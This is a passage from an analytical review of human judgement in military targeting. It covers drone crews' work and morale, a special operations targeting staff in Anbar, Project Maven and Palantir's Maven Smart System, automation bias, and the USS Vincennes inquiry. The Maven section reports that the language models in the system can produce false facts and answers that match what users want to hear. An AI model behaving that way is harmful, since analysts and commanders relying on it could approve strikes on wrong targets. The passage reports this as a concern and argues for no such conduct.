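Pilots often had a low opinion of the job. One who had flown the F-22 fighter said getting into it felt like putting on a second skin, while the Reaper's control station felt like the worst-designed system in history. At an Air National Guard base, a squadron commander whom Elish calls Colonel Weston told her his people called their work "making the donuts", after an old advertisement about a baker who gets up every morning to do the same job. The mission ran 24 hours a day with no end in sight, their shifts were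 staggered, and morale was very low.

The rest of the armed forces could be harsher. In February 2013 the Defense Secretary, Leon Panetta, announced a medal for people who affected combat without physical risk, including drone crews. Veterans' groups objected that it would rank above the Bronze Star, and military blogs passed around a picture of the medal with a video game controller hanging from the ribbon. Panetta's successor withdrew the medal within months. Elish adds in *(Dis)Placed Workers* (2018), a conference draft based on the same fieldwork, that the Air Force had no separate career track for drone pilots until 2011, ten years after the first mission controlled from the United States. Still, many sensor operators reportedly saw the assignment as a good career move rather than a demotion.

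Members of the 42nd Attack Squadron, a Reaper unit that Cullen describes, evidently thought that status had some effect on decisions about targets. They replaced the language of surveillance with that of fighter crews, so that the camera became a "targeting pod" and the intelligence coordinator an "intelligence crewmember". Cullen says the new terms were meant to influence the crews' priorities and make them more assertive. An assertive crew may be more willing both to tell a ground commander that it cannot confirm a weapon and to propose a strike. The change of vocabulary alone does not show which happened more often.

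A more obvious effect of low morale was that experienced people were leaving. Byrnes surveyed 114 pilots and sensor operators to find out why. If crews learn the equipment mainly from each other, as Cullen found, each departure also takes away some of the training.

### Killing as divided labour

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, treats this as a problem in how work is organised. In *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing* (2013), he compares the management of drone crews with Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of breaking factory jobs into small tasks that managers could measure and supervise. He argues that the armed forces have split pilots' work into specialised careers under technical supervision, and have also divided the decision to kill among people in the chain of command whom they designate as responsible.

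In the truck example, the analyst says what is in the video, the lawyer says whether an attack would be lawful on the facts supplied, the commander decides whether it is worth making, and the pilot asks whether he has clearance. All of them might do this carefully without anyone asking whether this is the truck that left the compound, since each may reasonably assume that someone else is responsible for that question.

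The division can also protect people. A lawyer who has not spent nine hours following the truck may notice how little connects it to an armed group, and several people have a chance to object. This protection depends on their having separate information, because five approvals that all rest on the sensor operator's choice at the bridge provide little more protection than one.

Video links also let senior officers intervene in the details of an operation. Elish repeats a report that General Wesley Clark, watching Predator video during the Balkan campaign, asked a commander when he was going to do something about two Serb tanks at the end of a bridge. A general in that position can overrule people who know far more about the scene, without any change in the formal division of labour, because he sees the same picture and perhaps feels that he knows as much as they do.

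Asaro's evidence comes from military studies, journalism and *5,000 Feet is the Best*, a short film by Omer Fast based on an interview with a drone pilot. This evidence is much better at showing how the work is arranged than how operators experience it. Weston's joke about doughnuts fits Asaro's account well, but Cullen's crews fit it less well because they spent years enlarging their part in the work. The two findings are compatible, since crews may have reduced the isolation of their jobs by building a larger network, and in doing so spread each decision across more people.

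### The "PlayStation mentality"

In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that operators who killed through screens from thousands of miles away risked developing a "PlayStation mentality". *Drone Personnel* (2017) collects similar claims from academics and activists. Medea Benjamin thought killing this way could blur the line between the virtual and real worlds, and Joseph Pugliese wrote of a causal disconnect between the operator and the killing. Many such claims draw on David Grossman's 1995 book *On Killing*, which argues that people naturally resist killing and that distance helps them overcome this resistance.

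*The Disposition of Drones*, a Places Journal article about a visit to the US Army's drone school, calls the image of the lone gamer a myth because several teams often share control. The truck also shows that the image doesn't fit the work. But Alston was describing a risk to operators' attitudes, and operators can be callous even when they work in teams.

Operators' accounts are better evidence, and many describe closeness to the people they target. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes members of British Reaper crews. A sensor operator whom he calls Zara remembered how frightened a man had been before her crew was cleared to fire a missile at him. She thought what his side was doing was horrendous, and said "that strike will stay with me forever". In an earlier article, *The Distance Paradox*, Lee argues that physical and psychological distance from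 the enemy had increased together through most of military history. Reaper crews broke this pattern because they were further away than almost anyone had been, yet saw the person on camera before, during and after the attack, whereas a fighter pilot would have flown home afterwards.

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, who had flown the F-16, Predator and Reaper, interviewed crews in thirteen squadrons and asked about their gaming habits. He found them mentally engaged in the work and affected by killing. They could both detach from it and connect with it, and their reactions varied with their position in the crew. This seems more believable than complete detachment or constant anguish. A sensor operator may need some detachment to hold a laser steady.

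Critics reasonably reply that closeness on a screen runs in one direction and may favour one side. Gregory, whom Elish cites on this point, argues that the military setting shapes what crews see and that they don't feel equally close to everyone. Lee's slides include a painful memory from Ross, a British mission intelligence coordinator, who was looking over an American Marine's shoulder through the camera when an explosion killed the Marine. Ross asked himself what he had missed. A US sensor operator told sUAS News that he would be on edge all day if something happened to a friend serving in Afghanistan. These crews plainly didn't treat their work as a game, but fear for the soldiers below, rather than detachment, may make someone quicker to mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle.

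Zara's account suggests that sympathy can extend to the enemy. Researchers cannot judge from either kind of feeling whether an identification was correct. An operator who has watched a man for three weeks may know when his children come home from school and still be wrong about why he visits a particular house. To find out whether closeness improves judgement, researchers would need to know who the people on the screen really were, and they cannot learn this from interviews with crews.

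The interviews also warrant caution. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a review of first-hand accounts, points out that few operators have spoken publicly and that security rules prevent them from giving much detail. Serving crews knew about the video game jokes and had strong reasons to reject them. Former crew members who contact journalists may have had unusually bad experiences. I expect both groups to overstate how emotional the job normally is, but probably not by so much that crews in general do treat it as a game.

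Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on an Air Force survey of more than 800 crew members, made between 2009 and 2011, in which researchers connected symptoms of stress more often with long and erratic schedules than with exposure to combat. High operational stress affected 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots, 41 per cent of sensor operators and 39 per cent of intelligence coordinators. It also affected 48 per cent of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that carries no weapons. Stress is sometimes offered as further proof that crews feel the weight of killing, but these findings suggest that it often has other causes.

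This agrees with what Elish heard from the officers she met, who complained of burnout and rarely brought up trauma. She warns that the stigma attached to post-traumatic stress could explain their silence, and that the Air Force had sponsored every study of its crews' mental health up to then. The schedule may affect the quality of decisions as much as the killing does. An operator at the end of a bad run of night shifts has to keep her attention on a road where nothing has happened for hours, and then choose between two trucks.

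The Air Force was slow to recognize that these crews needed a break from war. They fought from their home bases, so the rules on rest between deployments didn't cover them. According to From Balloons to Drones' *Flipping the Script*, the 20th Attack Squadron in Missouri was the first drone unit to get protected time out of combat, a 60-day period that began on 1 October 2020.

### What access cost the researchers

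Cullen had the best view of the work, but his public account is the least complete because redactions cover large parts of his thesis, including at least one entire page. In the thesis, he complains that people cannot have an informed discussion of drones without descriptions of what operators actually do, which Gregory finds ironic given the redactions.

He also belonged to the organisation he was studying, which must have helped him recognise skill an outsider would have missed, and crews would have had less to explain to him. Elish thinks his commitment to building respect for the crews may have limited his analysis. His observations came from training, where crews work with instructors and the missions may be scripted. Students asking "What is that?" is convincing evidence that the video was hard to read, but weaker evidence about how crews behave on a real mission when a commander is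 impatient for an answer.

Elish kept more distance but saw less. She spent months discussing a research partnership with the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, but the plan fell through. A Defense Department directive restricted her university research with military personnel so severely that journalists could get onto bases more easily than she could. She visited control stations used for training, but never saw a training session or a live operation. Officers told her she could not see the course manuals, partly because the companies that wrote them might worry about competitors.

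To protect the people who did talk to her, she disguised the bases and merged individuals into composite characters. Colonel Weston may be several officers, so readers cannot tell whether two of his opinions came from the same person. Most of her contacts were officers, so her account of status largely reflects the pilots' view. Her need for access also affected her vocabulary. Saying "remotely piloted aircraft" showed officers that she was not an immediate threat, but when she avoided the word "drone" at home, people suspected her of siding with the military.

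Asaro did not need to win a squadron's trust, but he depended on what the military, reporters and a film-maker had chosen to publish. Campo, by contrast, had commanded a squadron, and a young sensor operator might not tell a lieutenant colonel that she had stopped caring about the people on her screen.

### From remote control to machine identification

A later crew may have software that puts a box around the truck and follows it under the bridge. Some of these researchers' findings should still apply. People will have to work out what the box means, and if the designers have given them no way to question it, they will probably improvise one, as the Predator crews did with chat rooms. These unofficial channels would be worth studying in the new system because they are likely to show what its operators needed to make their judgments.

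The division of labour should also carry over and expand to include the software's developers, who are even further from the scene than the analyst in Florida. Fatigue will remain a problem, perhaps a worse one, because operators will have less to do once they no longer steer the camera.

I am less confident about the findings on trust. A pilot learns quickly that the autopilot has failed because the aircraft does something wrong. But if targeting software confuses two trucks, the missile can still hit the truck it was aimed at, and the crew may never hear that the driver was not the intended target. Crews then learn from experience to trust the system whether or not it is reliable.

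The closeness that Lee and Campo describe may not survive either, because it came from watching the same person for hours or weeks. If software does the watching and alerts an operator only when it has found something, she may see that person for half a minute before someone asks whether she agrees with the software.

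## Fieldwork and reporting from targeting staffs

The crews in Nevada mostly watched and attacked people whom a headquarters had already chosen. Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who later wrote with Goldfarb about prediction and judgement, saw how a staff makes such choices. In 2007 and 2008 he served as a naval reservist on the staff of a US special operations task force in Anbar, a mainly Sunni province in western Iraq. *Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) draws on more than 200 raids, in which the task force captured over 300 people in six months.

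The task force had about 400 members. Navy commandos (SEALs) went on the raids, while lower-status "techs" did most of the intelligence work, using PowerPoint, spreadsheets, e-mail and chat rooms. The study shows how an office can keep producing targets without learning whether they were the right ones. It is not evidence about automation itself, because the techs had no software that picked out targets.

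### From a tip to a raid in Anbar

The task force followed a cycle called find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse, which it copied from a larger and better-equipped special operations command. In theory, each raid would yield phones, documents and prisoners that led to the next raid, until the force had worked its way up to the insurgency's leaders.

Leads came from informants, telephone intercepts and drone video. The SEALs who handled informants had little experience doing so, and their reports could be as vague as a warning about a man with a moustache and a dishdasha, the robe many Iraqi men wear. They often discussed local politics with informants but recorded those conversations in a separate computer system or not at all. Technicians removed the origin of an intercept before passing it on, sometimes by disguising it as a report from an agent. Junior staff watched drone video for hours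 and saved clips in folders named after the current target, where nobody looking for anything else would find them.

Analysts combined these leads in diagrams of who was connected to whom. One analyst entered sheep as persons because a shepherd was using particular animals to smuggle weapons. A delivery boy could become a suspect through a line marked "associated". The three subordinate units started with men whom earlier SEAL teams, marines, militias or informants had called bad. Headquarters wrote the commander's guidance to fit those men, although analysts were supposed to use the guidance to decide which parts of the insurgency to look for. Headquarters also divided its list of the ten most wanted evenly among the units to avoid seeming to favour one.

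The analysts then condensed their information on a man into a few PowerPoint slides, called the target intelligence package. The slides tended to omit details such as an uncertain spelling of his name or an informant's grudge against him. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that armed forces increasingly fight a one-dimensional digital representation of the enemy, a description that already fit the Anbar slides.

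Next the unit waited for a trigger, such as activity on the man's mobile phone, to place him at an address. It often sent its plan to headquarters at the last minute, which left little time to refuse. If headquarters questioned the intelligence, the unit could answer that the raid would at least give its Iraqi partners practice. The commander was most likely to refuse a raid that put his own troops at too much risk. He also worried about "dry holes", raids on a house where the target was absent, because they wasted scarce aircraft and looked bad in the statistics. One military lawyer used the rules of engagement to hold raids back, while her successor used them to find ways to approve raids.

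After a successful raid, the unit circulated a slide with the word "Jackpot" in large coloured letters. The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no column for the target's name. Interrogators then questioned the prisoners. When they learned nothing, the SEALs tended to blame the interrogators, because the other explanation was that the SEALs had captured someone who was innocent or knew nothing. By then the unit had usually moved on to an unrelated lead.

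The commander in this process could say no and sometimes did, but he was mostly deciding whether the raid was safe and whether the man would be at home. It is hard to tell when anyone decided that the man was an insurgent. Lindsay saw little open pressure to keep quiet about doubts, but techs censored themselves, partly because producing targets let them join in the hunt. The hours already spent on a man also made him seem more important.

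### Data friction

Lindsay borrows the term "data friction" from Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, for the time, energy and attention that people spend collecting, checking, storing, moving and opening data, and for the errors that occur when data passes between people or formats. The task force had a lot of this friction. Its server held over a million files and gained 526 more on an average day, half of them duplicates. The name Mohammad had several spellings. A new SEAL team arrived every six months, dumped its predecessor's work into folders with names like "old shit" and built much the same thing again.

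Friction slowed the unit down, but Lindsay also makes the less obvious claim that it gave the unit traction. Suppose a technician has time to fix only one of two broken spreadsheets, one listing phone numbers that might locate a wanted man and the other recording which tribal leaders are quarrelling with each other. A SEAL is waiting for the phone numbers, so she fixes that one. After six months of such repairs, the unit has a fairly reliable way to find men to raid and almost no way to judge whether it should be raiding them. It sees mostly suspects when it looks at the province, which confirms its belief that the province needs raids.

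To learn whether the raids were weakening the insurgency, someone would have had to ask several offices for files and reconcile them by hand, and nobody had the time. The deployment was a success by the measures that were easy to count, such as raids, weapons found and prisoners sent to long-term detention, but the men at the top of the target list when it began were still there at the end.

Lindsay was the "nonlethal effects officer", in charge of the tribal contacts and civil projects that the SEALs neglected, and he warns that this affected his view. He observed one unit on one tour, could not record conversations, and had no way to measure how the raids affected the province or how many prisoners were the wrong people. His opinion that Anbar needed politics more than raids by late 2007 is open to dispute, but the spreadsheet was indisputably missing a column that a unit with a better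 strategy would have needed just as much.

He thinks drone strikes may allow better oversight than traditional raids, because the people who carry them out are far apart and have to share data that others can inspect. He therefore does not conclude that more computing makes matters worse. A single targeting system could in principle keep the record that the task force lacked, from the first report about a man to the discovery of who he was, but someone would still have to find out who he was and enter it.

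### From labelled video to the Maven Smart System

Maven began as an answer to one of the task force's problems, that drones recorded more video than anyone could watch. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* dates the project's founding to April 2017, under deputy defence secretary Robert Work, and its first battlefield use to that December. According to Lawfare, early users saw the software's detections in whatever program they already used for drone video. Google, the first big partner, gave up the contract after its employees protested, but its algorithms remained in use in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. The Maven team then kept them running through another company until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

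Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, described some of the early failures in the Democracy Now! interview *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Experienced screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms could not distinguish the two, which might differ by only three pixels. Microsoft, another contractor, decided at one point that finer categories were too hard and settled for "people" and "vehicles". The label "person" does not help an operator tell a fighter from a child. Manson added that this was an early case and does not represent the present software.

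The change from sorting video to choosing targets happened largely at the 18th Airborne Corps, an army headquarters that deploys at short notice. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps' commander, General Erik Kurilla, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the army's first "AI-enabled Corps". The corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By early 2024 the military was using the algorithms in operations. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) cites a Bloomberg feature in which an official of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said the algorithms had located rocket launchers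 in Yemen and ships in the Red Sea, and had helped narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria.

"Maven" now refers to two things, which explains some of the confusion about what it can do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes them in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The wider programme produces the recognition software. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, is the platform where staff see the software's detections alongside many other kinds of data. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

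In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a detected object appears in a yellow box. When the operator selects it, the system lists aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

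This removes a lot of data friction. It may also remove some checks, because a person who copies a detection from one system to another at least looks at it. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, lists automation and the compression of decisions among the sources of friction in targeting, so the net effect isn't obvious.

The system has spread quickly, though estimates of its growth differ. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for over two years, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users by 2026. Manson gave a figure of more than 25,000 accounts in March 2026. Palantir's claim looks doubtful unless it and Manson are counting very different things. Palantir also has a financial interest in the figure, since its contract has a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion, according to AFCEA,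 an association for military communications and intelligence.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence of how the system affects a staff comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Researchers interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched soldiers and developers at one exercise. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

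The comparison measures how many people it took to produce output that the army considered equal. The reduction in staff is remarkable even if the true ratio is much smaller than a hundred to one. But Probasco set out to explain how the corps had built the system and deliberately left out the details of its use, and the comparison includes no error rate. Kurilla had judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. Unless someone checked the targets, a cell that picked the wrong truck as fast as the 2003 cell picked the right one would look equally efficient.

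The wording also suggests that the 2,000 includes people who supported the 2003 cell, whereas the 20 are only those inside the corps's cell. Some of the work had moved out of the headquarters and so was not counted. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on the software. Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments. People also had to label the training pictures, about 10,000 for a single algorithm according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

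The settings also differed. In 2003 the staff were fighting a war against an enemy who hid, and their commanders would have to answer for civilian deaths. Scarlet Dragon was an exercise with practice targets. This is an advantage for research, because the organisers know what every target is and could publish the cell's error rate.

The claim has since been repeated with fewer qualifications. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had done targeting work that once required 2,000, and they used the ratio as a benchmark for what software might do in supplying ammunition and planning air missions. They date the result to 2022, while CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

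### Civilians in the headquarters

Anthony King, a professor of defence studies at Exeter, followed the same corps to Germany, where it ran American support for Ukraine in 2022. In *Digital Targeting* (2024), he argues that scholars have worried too much about swarms of autonomous drones, when armed forces have mainly used artificial intelligence to process data for intelligence and targeting.

He shows that this took new kinds of staff. Kurilla appointed a civilian chief technology officer. His successor, Christopher Donahue, set up a data cell of civilian and military experts and hired a technology executive from Exxon. The corps still could not organise all the data or write the algorithms itself, so it depended on Palantir for both. King, in *AI, Automation, and War*, expects this partnership to become as powerful as the military-industrial complex was in the last century. These civilians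 help to decide what counts as a target, as does whoever sets a detection threshold.

The soldiers' work changed too. In each 90-day cycle of exercises, developers altered the software and soldiers tried it and reported problems. When an algorithm got worse after the weather changed, the soldiers noticed and asked for a fix. Probasco also reports that operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, which is good evidence that at least some of them were still judging the machine. They had to notice the drop first, though, and that is easier in an exercise than on a real operation.

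King's account of Ukraine is more tentative. He infers, largely from press reports, that the corps may have helped to locate General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, whom a Ukrainian strike wounded in May 2022. Manson reports that the Americans once passed on the position of a Russian missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. The Americans called such tips "points of interest" because they did not want to count as direct participants in the war. The Ukrainians decided to fire, but they acted within 18 minutes on information they probably could not fully check.

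King's other case is a British army brigade that helped the city of Liverpool test its population for Covid in late 2020. A captain and a staff sergeant in the brigade's mapping cell worked out where the testing sites should go. They combined population maps, health records and traces of the virus in waste water, and found that their first sites had favoured "the worried well and the affluent". They then moved testing into poorer districts. King treats this as a rough model for finding insurgents with data. The analogy holds for the search method, but the Liverpool team could count who turned up at each site, so it learned within days when a site was in the wrong place. The task force in Anbar had no such count, and no one has shown that the staffs who use Maven have one.

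### "Accept, accept, accept"

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes interviewing an army artillery targeter who at first distrusted the software. He came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

This is one man's recollection, reported second-hand, and it does not establish automation bias, because he may have been accepting good suggestions. Its significance also depends on what "accept" meant. He may have been confirming that the object in the box was a launcher, in which case other people still had to decide whether to attack it, or adding it to a strike list, in which case his click was much closer to that decision. CSIS describes the checking of labels as "quick and straightforward", which is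 desirable for obvious cases but worrying for others. The most telling detail is probably that he could not see why the system had flagged an object, so he could only compare the picture with the label.

The system has since added large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, to its image recognition. Anthropic's Claude has powered this part of the system, but a dispute between the company and the Pentagon has put its future there in doubt. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models can process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about documents in ordinary language.

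An analyst can look at a wrong box on a photograph and reject it. To check a claim in a model-generated summary that vehicles have gathered at the same farm on three nights and probably belong to a rocket unit, she would have to open the underlying detections, which is the work the summary is meant to save her. Manson says that the military knows these models can produce false facts and answers that match what users want to hear, and does not yet have adequate remedies.

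### Seventeen seconds

Manson also reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had the language models, and 5,000 with them. The claim of a fivefold gain comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition. No published test supports it. Sources also word the claim differently. GZERO Media writes that the system can "process" the targets, while *Point, click, destroy* says the United States can "identify and hit" them.

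One reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds per target to review 1,000 targets in a day, and about 17 seconds per target to review 5,000. No headquarters would work like that, so the table shows how the time per target changes as a headquarters adds reviewers. It assumes 12-hour shifts, one reviewer for each target, and reviewers who do nothing else.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | People needed | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
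|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 100 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 208 | 416 | 5 hours | 1 hour |

A cell of 20, the size of the one in Probasco's study, would have about three minutes per target at the higher rate. It would need 100 people to have the same 14 minutes per target as at the lower rate. If the rules required two people to review each target separately, the times in the table would halve.

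Averages can mislead, because reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. If the ten on duty dismiss 4,500 of the 5,000 targets in five seconds each, they have 28 minutes for each of the remaining 500. Quick dismissals may miss real launchers, but they don't kill anyone by mistake. A staff that averages three minutes per target could therefore be careful or careless, depending on what it does with the targets it keeps.

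A target can also be processed without being struck. The United States said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, and the administration put the total at 11,000 by the 32nd day, or roughly 350 a day. If the system handled 5,000 targets a day throughout, about one in fourteen led to a strike, but nobody has published how many it handled. Staff had presumably prepared much of the first day's list in advance, and Manson notes that artificial intelligence was not solely responsible for the number. At 350 a day, ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have had 41 minutes for each target struck. Critics who divide the day by 5,000 and officials who point to the care taken over each strike may both be right about the same headquarters.

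Probasco reports that the army's leaders hope for 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, which would leave even less time for each one. If all 20 members of a cell were deciding at once, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A commander making every decision alone would have less than four seconds.

### How often the software is right

The accuracy figures that people still quote for Maven come from Manson's Bloomberg feature of late February 2024. She reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in snow. The figures are more than two and a half years old. They describe the recognition software, not the whole platform, and do not cover language models.

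Accuracy figures also don't show what kind of mistake the software made. Software described as 60 per cent accurate might find 60 tanks out of 100 and mark nothing else, which would make it a useful assistant. It might instead draw 100 boxes, of which 60 contain tanks and 40 contain tractors, which could get farmers killed.

The soldiers' 84 per cent also does not show how well a soldier and the software perform together. A soldier will catch many of the software's errors if the two misjudge different pictures, but she will often agree with its wrong answers if snow or poor light causes both to make mistakes.

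*Point, click, destroy* confirms that the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. It adds that in 2021 and 2022 the programme cut the number of algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use there. CSIS says the platform has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, which is plausible, but it gives no newer recognition rate. The 60 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable guide to the software in use now, and no newer figure is public.

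### What happens to the time saved

The military replies that commanders decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while software does in seconds what used to take hours or days. Manson accepts that commanders formally make the final call, but she worries that the work leading up to it now moves so fast that staff are losing the ability to cross-check.

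The better reply is that doing one part of the job faster gives staff more time to be careful with another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the gathering, they could spend many times longer on the analysis. This is believable given Lindsay's account of the shared drive in Anbar.

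Whether software gives people more time to analyse each target depends on how many people and targets there are afterwards. Suppose 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, the equivalent of 60 people analysing full time. If software now does all the gathering and 20 people spend all their time analysing the same number of targets, each target gets a third as much human analysis as before. Cukor's percentages were surely rough, and he was not describing the 2003 cell. Even so, an armed force can't cut its staff a hundredfold, keep up the number of targets and also claim to have given all the saved time to checking.

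The contractors claim even larger savings in labour. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in March 2026 that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the war with Iran one person had done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. By his numbers, each target took well under a thousandth of the labour. Sankar was selling the software, and he offered no measure of how good the targets were. At that rate, a person working 12 hours a day would have had about five minutes for each target.

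## Accident investigations of air defence crews

Staff who use Maven may have minutes for each target, and often nobody tells them whether the target was the right one. Air defence crews have less time, but when they destroy an airliner or an allied jet, someone soon reports it missing. An official inquiry usually follows, and investigators can sometimes compare what the crew said with what the computers recorded.

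Air defence crews have spent longer than anyone else supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) attributes this to the speed of the targets. In the Second World War, US Navy gunners still followed aircraft by hand, although the Mark 14 gunsight corrected their aim for the target's movement. Supersonic aircraft and missiles later left too little time for manual aiming. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, the United States developed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a gunner. It entered service around the end of the 1970s. At least 89 armed forces now operate air defence systems of some kind.

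### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that can track many aircraft at once and direct missiles at them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his findings make up most of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded each aircraft's path and many of the operators' button presses.

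The Airbus left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, about four minutes after the Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Aegis detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

About three minutes later, the identification supervisor read a military transponder code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. (A transponder is a radio that answers identification requests.) He had questioned the aircraft through a separate control that listened at a fixed distance, which he had set when the Airbus was near the airfield. The control did not follow the plane as it flew away, and he did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so Fogarty thought a military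 aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the four large screens. These screens showed the captain and his senior officers each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude. To check altitude, an officer had to look at a smaller readout on his console.

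Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He told his superior that he would engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior had no live data to check this, and agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. One officer said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. At 20 miles he held fire, against his air warfare adviser's request, because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. The tactical information coordinator reported accurately until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, then began to report, wrongly, that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

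| | Ship's tapes | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Civilian-type code 6760 throughout | Military code 1100, seen briefly, and civilian-type code 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| Altitude at 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet (one operator), 7,800 feet (another) |
| Vertical movement | Climbing until the missiles hit | Descending |
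| Speed near the time of firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Veering into an attack position |

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the Fourth of July, and an Iranian patrol plane to the west was in a position to guide a fighter. After Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, in 1987, new rules told commanders they did not have to be shot at before responding. Over the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could easily learn from this that an aircraft worth challenging was probably military. But the figures reflect which aircraft the ships chose to challenge, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single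 control centre in one week that July.

Conditions in the ship's operations room were also bad. One of the two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The main voice circuit was overloaded. The coordinator feared the gun battle was distracting his superiors, so he used every gap on the circuit to talk about the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

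After the hearings, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who thought the coordinator might have shown "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting the data to fit his conviction that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler error, in which the coordinator read out the range, which was falling, and his listeners mistook it for altitude. Three other people supported the report of a descent, but they may have got the idea from the same voice circuit.

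The operators' memories do little to help decide between the two explanations. One operator who remembered 7,800 feet said he could not get the figure out of his mind. Fogarty traced another man's memory of the same figure to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses giving the same wrong account.

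### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a simpler version of the story, in which Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected this output. The paper uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore had no "airliner" identification from the system to reject. A crew member had put the "F-14" label on the large screens.

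The machine's data were more accurate than the crew's account of them (Kahn et al.). Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the data alone. But a climbing aircraft with a civilian-type code could still have been military, because Iranian military aircraft had also used such codes and sometimes followed commercial routes.

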